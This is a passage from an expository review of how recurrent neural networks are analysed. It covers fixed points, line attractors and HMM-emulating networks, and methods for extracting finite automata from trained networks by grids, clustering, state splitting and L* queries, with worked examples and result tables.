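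They first compared the geometry of the states by measuring how well a linear transformation could match one network's states to another's on the same inputs. The networks grouped by architecture and activation function. On the context task, some untrained networks resembled trained ones more than trained tanh networks resembled trained ReLU networks. A high score on this measure is therefore poor evidence that two networks compute the same way.

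For the memory task, they also drew a graph of each network's fixed points by starting the network 100 times from states near each point and recording which fixed point it reached. These graphs were very similar across architectures, with the same kind of attractors and saddle points that Sussillo and Barak had found. The fixed points for the sine-wave task also resembled Sussillo and Barak's in every architecture.

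The agreement has limits. The graph comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with an unusual number, less than 10 percent of the total. This removed some of the disagreement the comparison was meant to detect. On the context task, all architectures had approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of their fixed points still differed by activation function. Simple recurrent networks added up the input along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, whereas gated networks used many such directions. These comparisons did not include interventions on the states or weights.

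### How exact a line attractor has to be

Almost any change to the weights destroys an exact line attractor, because one eigenvalue has to stay exactly on the border between growth and decay. Training is also unlikely to produce one. This has led some researchers to doubt that continuous attractors can describe real memories.

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) uses a theorem about small perturbations. The theorem applies to bounded attractors, such as rings, that pull in nearby states strongly enough compared with any movement along the attractor. After a small enough change to the system, a ring close to the original remains and still attracts nearby states, though the states on it may now move slowly.

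For example, suppose that the remembered angle θ on a perturbed ring drifts according to

dθ/dt = −0.001 sin(4θ)

Only eight fixed points remain, four of them stable. But the angle moves at most 0.001 radians per unit of time, so it changes by less than 3 degrees over 50 units, and the ring works as a continuous memory in short trials. After a few thousand units, the angle has almost always settled near one of the four stable angles, and only the quarter of the circle it started in can be recovered. Over very long trials, a finite automaton with four states describes the ring's behavior.

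As with Sussillo and Barak's sheet of slow points, the drift matters only if the task lasts long enough. Activity along the sentiment network's slowest direction persisted several times longer than an average review. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) measured the drift directly in networks that had to remember a location for a later eye movement. The combined activity of the units in these networks scales down each unit's activity. The highest speed along the set of slow points was around 0.001 to 0.0001, and similar structures appeared with different random seeds and network sizes.

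### Networks that imitate hidden Markov models

Fixed points are less informative when a network depends on a constantly changing input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks of ReLU units to produce random sequences of three symbols with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model's output. The networks' only input was fresh random noise at every step. The hidden Markov models included chains of two to five hidden states, a fully connected model with three states and a cycle of four.

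Without noise, every trained network went to a single fixed point, so noise was not pushing the network between separate attractors for each hidden state. With noise, the state moved around closed orbits and lingered in slow regions that favored different symbols. From the same state in a slow region, the network could leave or stay depending on the noise. Once it left, it moved to the next slow region in almost the same way whatever the noise.

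Torre and colleagues traced these departures to six units in the network that imitated the two-state chain. Three started the move in one direction and three started the return. In the slow regions, the inputs to these units stayed below the ReLU threshold until noise accumulated by two larger groups of units pushed them above it. Silencing one set of three trapped the state in its slow region, and so did cutting off the noise to the larger group that drove that set. As a control, they cut off the noise to units outside the larger groups, which did not prevent the switching. The main tests concerned only one network.

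The slow regions resemble the states of an automaton, but they do not match the original model's hidden states one to one. Networks that imitated longer chains had no more slow regions than the network that imitated the two-state chain. In the longer chains, the intermediate hidden states only mix the symbol probabilities of the two end states, and the networks produced these mixtures by aligning their output weights differently with the orbit. Counting the slow regions would therefore not have revealed how many hidden states the original model had. By contrast, the states in van Rossem and Saxe's parity network merged into a finite automaton that reduced to the minimal one.

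The network may also imitate the two-state model's timing imperfectly. The model has a 5 percent chance of leaving its current state at every step, however long it has been there, so its stays average 20 steps but vary widely. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as "quasi-periodic", which suggests more regular stays. Three of their four similarity measures depend only on single symbols or neighboring pairs, so they could miss this difference, while the fourth compares whole sequences.

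## Extracting automata by dividing up the state space

Fixed points and eigenvalues describe how a network's maps move its state. An older method ignores the shape of the maps. It divides the state space into regions, records which region each symbol leads to, and writes the result as a finite automaton. Researchers developed many versions of this procedure between about 1989 and 2006. Some wanted to understand the network, while others only wanted the automaton. Interest has continued, partly for practical reasons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that credit scoring and medical diagnosis can require people to validate a model before they use it.

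### From clusters to transition tables

The first studies only clustered the states. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues could match their clusters to automaton nodes because they already knew the automaton. But a cluster diagram doesn't show which cluster follows which, so it is of little help if the network has learned a different automaton. So in the early 1990s, researchers began to record the transitions between clusters as well.

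Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the same four steps in most of the resulting methods:

1. Divide the continuous state space into a finite number of regions.
2. Run the network on input strings and note its region and output after each symbol.
3. Build a machine from these transitions, with one state for each region that the network visited.
4. Merge machine states that give the same answers for every possible continuation.

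The methods differ mainly in the first two steps. Some use a grid to divide the state space, and others use k-means or a similar clustering algorithm. Some search systematically through all short strings, and others record the network while it reads its training or test data. All but one of the methods that Jacobsson reviewed examine the network's state, and the exception uses only the inputs and outputs.

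A machine extracted from recorded data may be nondeterministic, because two states in the same region can lead to different regions on the same symbol. Jacobsson describes several remedies. Schellhammer and colleagues discarded the less frequent of the conflicting transitions. Manolios and Fanelli repeated the clustering from new random centers until the machine was deterministic, though that might never happen. Tiňo and Vojtek kept all the transitions and gave them probabilities.

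### A grid on a two-unit network

The most widespread method uses a grid. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call it dynamic state partitioning. It divides each unit's range into q equal intervals, so N units give qᴺ cells. It tries every symbol from the network's initial state, then does the same from each newly reached cell. The first state to reach a cell represents that cell. If a later string reaches the same cell, the method records the transition and follows that path no further. The search ends when it finds no new cells, usually after visiting only a small fraction of the qᴺ cells.

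An example network has two units, x and y. At each step, x becomes x/2 + a/2, where a is the input symbol, 0 or 1. Unit y outputs 1 (accept) if the new x is at least 0.75 and 0 (reject) otherwise. If both units start at 0, the network accepts exactly the strings that end in 11. The table shows the search results with two and with three intervals per unit. The numbers in brackets are the new values of x.

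| q | Cell | First x in the cell | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P: x below 1/2, reject | 0 | P (0) | Q (0.5) |
| 2 | Q: x from 1/2, reject | 0.5 | P (0.25) | R (0.75) |
| 2 | R: x from 1/2, accept | 0.75 | P (0.375) | R (0.875) |
| 3 | P: x below 1/3, reject | 0 | P (0) | Q (0.5) |
| 3 | Q: x from 1/3 to 2/3, reject | 0.5 | P (0.25) | R (0.75) |
| 3 | R: x from 2/3, accept | 0.75 | Q (0.375) | R (0.875) |

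With q = 2, the result is the smallest correct automaton. With q = 3, the cut is in the wrong place. The string 110 leaves x at 0.375, in the same cell as 0.5, the state after a single 1. Another 1 takes 0.5 to 0.75, which the network accepts, and 0.375 to 0.6875, which it rejects. The automaton treats the two states alike, so it wrongly accepts 1101. It classifies the other 30 strings of up to four symbols correctly, but gets about one in twelve long random strings wrong.

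A finer grid does not necessarily help. Every even q puts a cut at 0.5 and gives a correct automaton. For example, q = 4 produces four states, and the last step merges two of them. If q is odd, 0.5 falls inside a cell, which leads to an error like the one above, though perhaps only after a longer run of 1s.

The extracted automaton behaves exactly like the network would if, after every symbol, its state jumped to the first state that the search recorded in the same cell. In the example, the jump from 0.375 to 0.5 causes the error. In a network whose states drift, such jumps can remove errors.

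### Automata that outperform their networks

Giles and colleagues tested the method on an automaton they had not seen. A program generated the ten-state automaton at random and used it to label 1,000 short strings for training. They trained two second-order networks with six units and two with ten, and three of the four learned to classify the training strings. Most values of q gave a different machine for each network, usually with more than 100 states. But the same ten-state machine came from one ten-unit network at q = 2 and from the successful six-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4, and they correctly guessed that it was the original. The networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1 percent, while the extracted automaton makes no errors at any length.

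They also extracted automata during training on Tomita language 4. The number of states rose and then fell to four, whatever the value of q. Van Rossem and Saxe later saw a similar rise and fall in their parity network.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the method on a larger scale. They used another random ten-state automaton and five training lists of 50 to 1,000 strings, and trained 25 eight-unit networks on each list. They extracted automata from every network, using values of q from 2 to 10, and discarded any automaton that misclassified a training string. The table gives average error rates in percent for three of the lists.

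| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Smallest remaining automaton | Other remaining automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |
| 300 | up to 15 | 9.74 | 3.21 | 4.93 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89 | 12.39 | 24.93 |
| 100 | up to 15 | 38.09 | 38.19 | 38.63 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47.47 | 37.38 | 40.82 |

For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the smallest automaton was almost perfect even where its network made many errors. The search usually reaches every cell it needs with short strings, so it records states before they have drifted far, and the automaton starts every transition from one of these states. The other automata came from finer grids and did little better than the networks on long strings, probably because a jump within a small cell corrects only a small part of the drift.

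Omlin and Giles conjectured that the best choice is always the smallest automaton that fits the training data. The search can find it by raising q from 2 until an automaton fits. But extraction can't make up for missing data. With 100 training strings, the automata did as poorly as the networks on short strings.

An automaton that outperforms its network is, for that very reason, an inexact description of it. On the strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks trained on 1,000 strings were wrong 4.59 percent of the time and their smallest automata 0.02 percent. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 4.57 percent of the strings. In 2005, Jacobsson had reviewed the field in an article also called *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which defends extraction as a middle level of analysis between abstract theory and performance scores. The thesis of 2006 takes four criteria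 from an earlier survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle:

- accuracy: how well the extracted rules classify new examples
- fidelity: how closely the rules match the network's behavior
- consistency: whether different networks trained on the same task give equivalent rules
- comprehensibility: how readable the rules are, or how few of them there are

Someone who wants to learn the language needs accuracy most, while someone who wants to explain the network needs fidelity most. Giles and colleagues chose the machine that appeared most often, using consistency as a guide to accuracy.

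### Nearby states that separate

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that these methods can find automata that are not there. Grids and clusters group nearby states, but nearby states can have very different futures and so belong to different functional states.

Kolen's example was a network of three tanh units with fixed weights and no changing input. It output A when the first unit was below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the points were still close together, though the ball had begun to stretch. At step 7 they lay on both sides of the output boundary, so some gave A and others B. By step 17 they were spreading out along a sheet, and by step 50 they had filled the attractor.

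Smaller cells only delay uncertainty about a system's later states. If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into thirds, the chaotic doubling map sends states in the lower third to the lower or middle third, states in the middle third to the upper or lower, and states in the upper third to the middle or upper. Every cell therefore has two possible successors, although the map is deterministic. Making the cells a thousand times smaller adds only about ten steps of prediction, because the distance between two nearby states doubles at each step.

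The grid search does not reveal such a failure. It follows only one state from each cell, so it produces a deterministic automaton even from a chaotic network.

But Kolen's network had no task, and its weights made it chaotic. By Casey's structure theorem, a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation keeps a separate region for each automaton state. States may move chaotically within a region, but they cannot scatter across several, so the objection does not apply to such a network. The networks that Omlin and Giles constructed by hand have such regions, and training can apparently produce them too. Manolios and Fanelli's *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994) reports that networks trained only on short strings often correctly classified every test string, up to length 1,000.

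The objection still applies to many other trained networks, such as those whose states drift and those that count by magnifying small differences. An analyst therefore has to check that the automaton is robust before trusting it, for example by comparing results at two resolutions, as Blair and Pollack did.

Kolen accepted that none of this matters if the goal is only to find an automaton, because the researcher then throws the network away. He compared this use of networks to interior methods in linear programming, which cross the inside of the space of possible solutions instead of following its edges. But he pointed out that efficient algorithms for learning automata already existed, such as Dana Angluin's query-based algorithm.

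### One rotating point, two languages

Kolen's other objection was that a system's apparent complexity depends on how someone observes it. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, call this the observers' paradox. They describe a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half and l if it is in the left. A sentence is a run of r's followed by a run of l's.

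If the point turns 50 degrees between observations, each half of the circle contains three or four observations, and the possible sentences are rrrrllll, rrrrlll and rrrllll. At lower speeds the runs are longer, but the two runs in a sentence still differ in length by at most one symbol. Together, the sentences from all speeds form a context-free language that is not regular, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's, which has no upper limit.

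If the observer divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, the three runs in a sentence again have nearly equal lengths. The sentences from all speeds then form a context-sensitive language that is not context-free, although the points move as before. Even with two regions, an observer who counts three successive runs, rather than two, as one sentence gets a context-sensitive language. Kolen and Pollack concluded that computational complexity "cannot be an intrinsic, objective property" of a physical system.

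With two regions, a single point moving at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, and a finite automaton can generate these in any order. The context-free language appears only when the observer combines points with ever lower speeds. Kolen and Pollack anticipated this and described a single system whose speed varies slowly and chaotically. When they plotted the length of each run of r's against the length of the following run of l's, the points lay along a diagonal. In a regular language, every sufficiently long string contains a part that can repeat any number of times. If that part consisted only of r's or only of l's, the plot would show horizontal or vertical lines instead. But the plotted runs are at most several hundred symbols long, and a large enough finite automaton could produce them too.

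The paradox also has less force for a trained network, which includes its own output rule, than for the rotating point, whose output the observer has to supply. Pollack's definition of a dynamical recognizer includes the decision function along with the input maps. Applying a different decision function to the same states therefore gives a different recognizer, which can accept a different language without paradox.

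The observer still chooses the grid, but each grid is only a guess about the functional states, and the network's outputs can refute it. In the two-unit example, the automaton from q = 3 is wrong about the network because it accepts 1101, which the network rejects. Omlin and Giles show three different automata extracted from one network, at q = 3, 6 and 8. All three fit the training set, but they classify other strings differently, so at most one of them can match the network exactly.

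The observer has more freedom when the outputs are graded and someone has to decide which differences count. Kolen and Pollack's argument is stronger for the brain, their main concern, because nobody has specified in advance which events are symbols or where a sentence ends.

### A hundred states or four eigenvectors

Even an accurate automaton can be a poor explanation. The network trained by hill-climbing to recognize aⁿbⁿ up to n = 49 matches an automaton with 100 states. Fifty states count the a's that have arrived, from 0 to 49. Another 49 count the b's still due, from 48 down to 0, and the last is a trap state for strings that have broken the pattern. Wiles and colleagues prefer to describe the network by four eigenvectors, two at each fixed point.

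They support this choice with an argument by Walter Savitch about finite languages. An automaton that accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of a's and at most ten billion symbols is enormous, but two states are enough without the length limit, so it is simpler to describe the strings as part of an infinite language. Wiles and colleagues call data "essentially context-free" if their simplest description is as part of a context-free language. They acknowledge that simplicity depends on the terms available for the description.

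The two descriptions differ most in what they imply about untested strings. An automaton extracted when the network could count to 42 would have 86 states, and its table would give no indication that the network might also handle n = 43. When one weight update raised the limit from 42 to 49, the automaton would have gained 14 states, while the product of the two rates had to change only slightly.

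However, besides the "four eigenvectors", the dynamical description needs the positions of the two fixed points, the four eigenvalues and the line that separates the predictions, or about 14 numbers in all. The network itself has about 16 weights and biases, so the description is hardly shorter. But the description's numbers have a clear meaning, since the product of the rates gives a rough upper limit on how far the network can count.

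A table of 100 states is also a weak alternative, because "a counter that stops at 49" is just as symbolic and much shorter. But the 49 has to be found by testing the network, whereas the rates come from its weights and help explain why the counter has a limit.

An automaton describes a regular language more compactly than a network's weights do. Omlin and Giles's eight-unit networks had 128 weights, while the ten-state automaton they were trained on has 20 transitions. If the network is robust, those transitions also predict its answers on strings of any length.

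### Splitting states by their behavior

Jacobsson's own method, CrySSMEx (the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), chooses its regions by what the states do instead of how close together they are. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (2007), describe a version that works as follows:

1. Record the network's states, inputs and outputs on a set of strings, and put all the states into one group.
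2. Build a machine with one state per group, using the observed frequencies as probabilities.
3. If the states in a group give different outputs, split the group by output.
4. If the outputs agree but the same symbol leads to different groups, split by destination, using the symbol whose destination is least certain.
5. Merge groups if the recorded data give no sign that their future outputs could differ.
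6. Rebuild the machine and repeat from step 3 until every output and transition is certain.

In the two-unit example, the first split separates the accepting states, with x of at least 0.75, from the rest. The rejecting group is ambiguous, because reading a 1 leads to acceptance from only some of its states. The second split therefore falls at x = 0.5, which is never a boundary in a grid with an odd number of equal intervals per axis. Transitions between the three resulting groups are deterministic, so the method stops. States with x at 0.01 and 0.49 end up in the same group, and a state with x at 0.51 is in another.

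Blair and Pollack's splitting procedure follows the same principle, but it needs a lattice that covers the state space. CrySSMEx needs only recorded states, so it can handle far more units. It also produces a usable machine after every round. If nearby states move apart, as in Kolen's network, the machine shows this as uncertain transitions, whereas the grid search does not show it.

Jacobsson and colleagues applied the method to a network with 1,000 linear recurrent units, whose weights were random and untrained. Two further layers learned to predict the next word in an artificial language of 30 words. During training, women and girls appeared only as subjects and men and boys only as objects. The network still predicted correctly when these roles were reversed, as in "boys that see girl like woman". The researchers recorded its states on 200 sentences of this form and classified each output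 as a noun, a singular verb, a plural verb, "that" or the end of the sentence.

The first split gave a machine with five states, one for each predicted class. After "that", the machine moved at random to the state for singular verbs or the one for plural verbs, although the network always matched the verb to the noun. The next split increased the number of states to seven. The observer's choice matters again here, because the first split would have been different if the researchers had distinguished all 30 words instead of five classes.

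The merging step can fail if the recordings contain no transitions out of a group, because nothing then distinguishes that group's future from that of any other group with the same output. Under the looser merging rule in this version, such a group could cause all the others to merge, which would return the method to its starting point. Jacobsson and colleagues say this did not happen in their experiments.

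The machine can also suggest abilities that the recordings do not test. The five-state machine contains a loop that allows relative clauses to nest without limit, as in "boy that sees girls that like boys that", although every recorded sentence had only one relative clause. The largest eigenvalue of the network's recurrent weight matrix has a magnitude of 0.7, so after 20 more words, even the slowest-fading trace of a word has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original size. Any realistic amount of noise would eventually erase the network's record of whether the first noun was singular or plural.

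## Extracting automata by asking the network questions

Methods based on grids or clustering usually divide up the state space before extraction begins, and grids become impractical in large networks. Interest in extraction revived after 2017, when researchers began to build automata from a network's outputs on chosen strings. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

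### Angluin's algorithm on language 4

L* assumes a teacher who knows a regular language and answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the teacher must give a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

The algorithm keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string read so far and each column for a possible continuation. The entry records whether the two joined together are in the language. Versions of L* differ in how they use counterexamples. The one below follows *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) and adds every suffix of a counterexample as a new column. For Tomita language 4 (strings without 000), it works as follows:

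1. The table starts with one column, for the empty continuation, and a row for the empty string. L* adds a row for each one-symbol extension, here 0 and 1. All three strings are in the language, so their rows are identical, and the first proposal has a single state that accepts everything.
2. The teacher rejects this proposal and gives the counterexample 000.
3. L* adds columns for 0, 00 and 000 and fills them in with membership queries. The row for 0 now differs from the row for the empty string, because 0 followed by 00 is not in the language. The string 0 therefore becomes a second state, and L* adds rows for its extensions, 00 and 01.
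4. The row for 00 is also new, and so is the row for 000. After that, every extension has the same row as an existing state, so L* can fill in all the transitions and make its second proposal.

| String so far | Nothing more | then 0 | then 00 | then 000 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes | yes | no | A |
| 0 | yes | yes | no | no | B |
| 00 | yes | no | no | no | C |
| 000 | no | no | no | no | D |
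| 1, 01, 001 | yes | yes | yes | no | A |
| 0000, 0001 | no | no | no | no | D |

The second proposal is the correct four-state automaton. It took 24 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

Each row lists the answers for a few of a string's possible continuations. Strings with different rows therefore belong to different functional states, and L* never proposes more states than the smallest correct automaton has.

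### A network as the teacher

Running the network on a string and reading its decision answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are much harder, because the network and the automaton would have to agree on infinitely many strings. Testing random strings may take a long time to reveal a small difference.

Weiss and colleagues therefore compare each proposal with a second automaton. They build it from the network's states, much as in the grid search, but divide the state space very coarsely, starting with a single region. If the two automata disagree about a string, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running the network on that string shows which.

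The comparison runs each string through the network and the proposed automaton together, tracking which region contains each network state. If the network and the automaton give different answers for a string, that string is a counterexample. A conflict also arises when network states in the same region correspond to different states of the automaton.

Suppose the network's states after the empty string and after 0 lie in the same region, but the proposal assigns them to A and B. The continuation 00 separates A from B, so the method runs the network on 00 and 000. If the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, the proposal is right and the region is too coarse, so the method splits it. If the network accepts 000, the proposal is wrong, and the method gives 000 to L* as a counterexample.

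With only one region, this comparison would accept the one-state proposal from the first round. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. They also make the first split along the ten units where the conflicting states differ most, which gives up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds only one region.

Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that they match the network.

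The method found the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each, from GRUs with two layers of 100 units. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on randomly generated automata. Within 30 seconds per network, 36 of the extractions produced exactly the language the network had been trained on. One stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. On the networks trained on ten-state automata, a grid that divided each unit's range into two intervals had not produced a complete automaton after 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

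Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses with letters in between. This language is not regular, and with each counterexample L* produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting. After 400 seconds, the automata were correct to depth 8 and agreed with their networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When the researchers used random sampling to answer the equivalence queries instead, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3.

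### Errors behind perfect test scores

One of the last counterexamples from the GRU was a string with unbalanced parentheses, which the network accepted even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

Their clearest example is an LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. This is unsurprising, because a random string over the network's 38 symbols ends in .net only about once in two million tries. The test set also missed these errors, and it could share the training set's gaps because both came from the same generator.

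Agreement on sampled strings is therefore limited evidence that an automaton matches a network, even when the sample is large. If the two disagree on 0.6 percent of random strings, a sample of 500 has about a 5 percent chance of showing no difference. The sample also provides little evidence about the kinds of string it rarely contains.

Even an automaton that agreed with the network on every string would not identify the network's mechanism. L* builds the smallest automaton that fits the network's answers, so two networks that give the same answers yield the same automaton. For parity, that automaton has two states whether the network alternates between two attracting states, rounds its state at every step, or reflects a number without correcting errors. Weiss and colleagues use the network's internal states, but only to search for counterexamples.

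Researchers who extract automata can reply that they want to predict and check what a network does, and that they don't need to know its mechanism to do this. A misclassified string is an error regardless of how the network computes its answer, and extraction can find such strings even when it fails to produce an accurate automaton. For the email network, L* reached 134 states after 178 seconds, and that automaton did little better than chance on the training set, but the network did misclassify the strings found during the extraction. Proving that a network has no errors is harder, because a proof about an automaton applies to the network only if the two are equivalent, and this method cannot guarantee that.

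### Clustering by language and architecture

Other researchers returned to clustering. Wang and colleagues studied extraction from second-order networks in 2017. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained simple recurrent networks, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and MI-RNNs, which approximate second-order networks with fewer weights. They extracted 130 automata for each combination of architecture and Tomita language, using k-means with 3 to 15 clusters.

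All the networks classified their training strings perfectly, and every architecture gave correct automata for the easier languages at least some of the time. Only second-order networks and MI-RNNs ever gave correct automata for languages 5 and 6. In these two languages, changing any one symbol of an accepted string makes it rejected, so very similar strings need different answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates of LSTMs and GRUs may distinguish automaton states even when those states do not form separate clusters.

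High accuracy did not always mean a correct automaton. For language 2, the automata extracted from simple recurrent networks were close to 100 percent accurate, but only about 10 percent of them were exactly right.

Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because Weiss and colleagues extracted languages 5 and 6 from GRUs. Merrill and Tsilivis later did so from simple recurrent networks, even with k-means. Their networks had learned from longer strings with a label for every prefix, whereas Wang and colleagues used strings of at most 16 symbols with one label at the end. The extra labels may have made the states cluster more clearly.

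*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) compared clustering with L* on 3,600 networks. The two methods gave similar accuracy on well-trained networks for the Tomita languages. But for language 5, whose smallest automaton has four states, L* sometimes produced automata with more than 200 states, while clustering usually produced ones with fewer than ten. L* became less reliable when training stopped early, and on languages of nested brackets some of its automata did worse than guessing.

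Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the more stable method, but they scored the automata on the true languages, not on agreement with the networks. A large automaton can accurately describe a network that makes many small errors, and clustering may look better because it leaves out those errors. Leaving them out would be a disadvantage for someone who wants to find the network's faults.

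### Do network states match automaton states?

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, started from the known automaton instead of extracting one. They trained networks on about 500 random regular languages, with 1,000 strings per language, and recorded the state of the network and the state of the smallest automaton for the language after every symbol. They then trained a classifier, called a decoder, to predict the automaton state from the network state.

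The decoders were often wrong, especially for larger automata, and nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues therefore merged automaton states step by step, each time choosing the pair whose merger most improved the decoder. This usually took only a few mergers to reach 90 percent accuracy, fewer than merging states at random. In a language of simple email addresses, the first mergers joined states in which the automaton was reading the same kind of letters at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the first mergers joined states at the same position in the string.

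They conclude that the networks represent a simplified version of the automaton. But the states of a smallest automaton are functional states, so a network that really merged two of them would give a wrong answer on some continuation. If its state no longer recorded whether it had read an @, for example, it might accept an address like 25.net. Either the networks made such errors, or they kept the states apart in a way the decoders did not detect.

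Later results suggest that better training removes much of the merging. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained networks on 59 regular languages with 50,000 strings each. A linear classifier perfectly separated all the automaton states in 91 percent of the 1,350 networks that were at least 80 percent accurate. This figure was measured on the same recorded states used to fit the classifier, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

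The classifier was given the correct automaton states, which someone extracting an unknown automaton doesn't have. Muškardin and colleagues therefore also tested what they call the clustering hypothesis, that states close together in a network mean the same thing. They called a clustering perfect if no cluster mixed network states from different automaton states. K-means produced a perfect clustering in 58 percent of the networks when it used eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states. Where it succeeded, the extracted automaton reduced to the correct one.

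Another algorithm, mean shift, was perfect for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it sometimes divided about 2,500 recorded states into as many as 1,500 clusters, and mixing is easy to avoid when a cluster has only one or two members.

GRUs gave the clearest clusters and simple recurrent networks with ReLU units the least clear, perhaps because ReLU activations have no upper limit. Clusters became purer as accuracy rose during training. In networks that stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, the clusters stayed equally pure at those lengths, unlike the blurred clusters Zeng and colleagues saw in 1993. But the worst k-means clusterings were badly mixed, and Muškardin and colleagues warn against relying on clustering alone in safety-critical systems.

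### Merging states and training past convergence

Merrill and Tsilivis start from an automaton that is too large and shrink it:

1. Run the network on a few hundred short strings and record its state and its answer after every prefix.
2. Build a tree-shaped automaton with a separate state for every prefix. It reproduces the network's answers on these strings but doesn't generalize.
3. Merge two automaton states if the network gives the same answer in both and its state vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.
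4. Reduce the result to the smallest equivalent automaton.

The threshold of 0.99 suits a saturated network of 100 tanh units. Two states that differ in one unit have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the method keeps them apart.

With 300 strings, the method found the correct automaton in every run for languages 1 to 6 and in three of five runs for language 7. K-means matched it on the first six but scored only 57 percent on language 7. But lowering the method's threshold to 0.5 for language 2 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string.

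The networks reached 100 percent accuracy within one or two epochs, but further training made extraction easier. For language 6, extraction needed far fewer strings after 20 epochs of training than after two. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after step 3 also tended to fall as training continued, though it sometimes jumped suddenly. Merrill and Tsilivis think that growing weights push the network towards its saturated version. In Van Rossem and Saxe's later parity experiment, states similarly merged after the training loss had reached zero.

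### Automata for networks that output probabilities

Many networks predict a probability for each possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting. A probabilistic automaton does the same, with one set of probabilities for each of its states. L* cannot extract such an automaton directly from a network, because a network can produce infinitely many slightly different sets of probabilities, and L* would treat each as a new state.

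Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, solve this with a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Two rows of the table count as equal if no entry differs by more than t. Each entry is the probability of a continuation's last symbol, given everything before it. Whole-string probabilities would not work because they are close to zero for every long string.

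A tolerance creates a new problem. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.38 count as equal, and so do 0.38 and 0.46, but 0.30 and 0.46 do not. The algorithm therefore needs extra steps to turn rows into states:

1. Group similar rows.
2. If the same symbol leads from one group to several others, split the group accordingly. Repeat until every transition is unambiguous.
3. Split the groups further until every pair of rows within a group is within the tolerance.
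4. Repeat step 2, because the new splits may have made some transitions ambiguous again.

Each group becomes a state, with probabilities averaged over its rows. To answer an equivalence query, the method samples up to 500 strings from the network and the automaton and looks for a prefix after which their predictions differ by more than t. If it finds one, it adds all the prefixes of that string to the table as rows.

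Weiss and colleagues compared this method with three others. The spectral method builds a weighted automaton by factoring a matrix of the network's outputs, but the automaton may not give valid probabilities. ALERGIA builds a probabilistic automaton from sampled strings by merging states with similar predictions. An n-gram model predicts from only the last few symbols. The table shows how often each extracted model disagreed with an LSTM about the most likely next symbol. The last three sources come from a sequence-prediction competition.

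| Source of the training strings | Symbols | Weighted L* | States found by L* | Spectral | ALERGIA | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic version of Tomita 5 | 2 | 0% | 4 | 0% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| Competition set 2 (synthetic) | 10 | 8.0% | 962 | 26.3% | 41.9% | 27.8% |
| Competition set 4 | 33 | 30.1% | 4,999 | 45.3% | 63.9% | 9.9% |
| Competition set 6 | 60 | 59.3% | 5,000 | 70.5% | 68.7% | 28.5% |

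The n-gram model fails on the Tomita source because it cannot track parity over an unlimited history. In natural data, though, recent symbols provide much of the information needed for prediction, as they did for the predictors that Tiňo and colleagues built from untrained networks. On the natural data, weighted L* reached its limit of about 5,000 rows without a good match.

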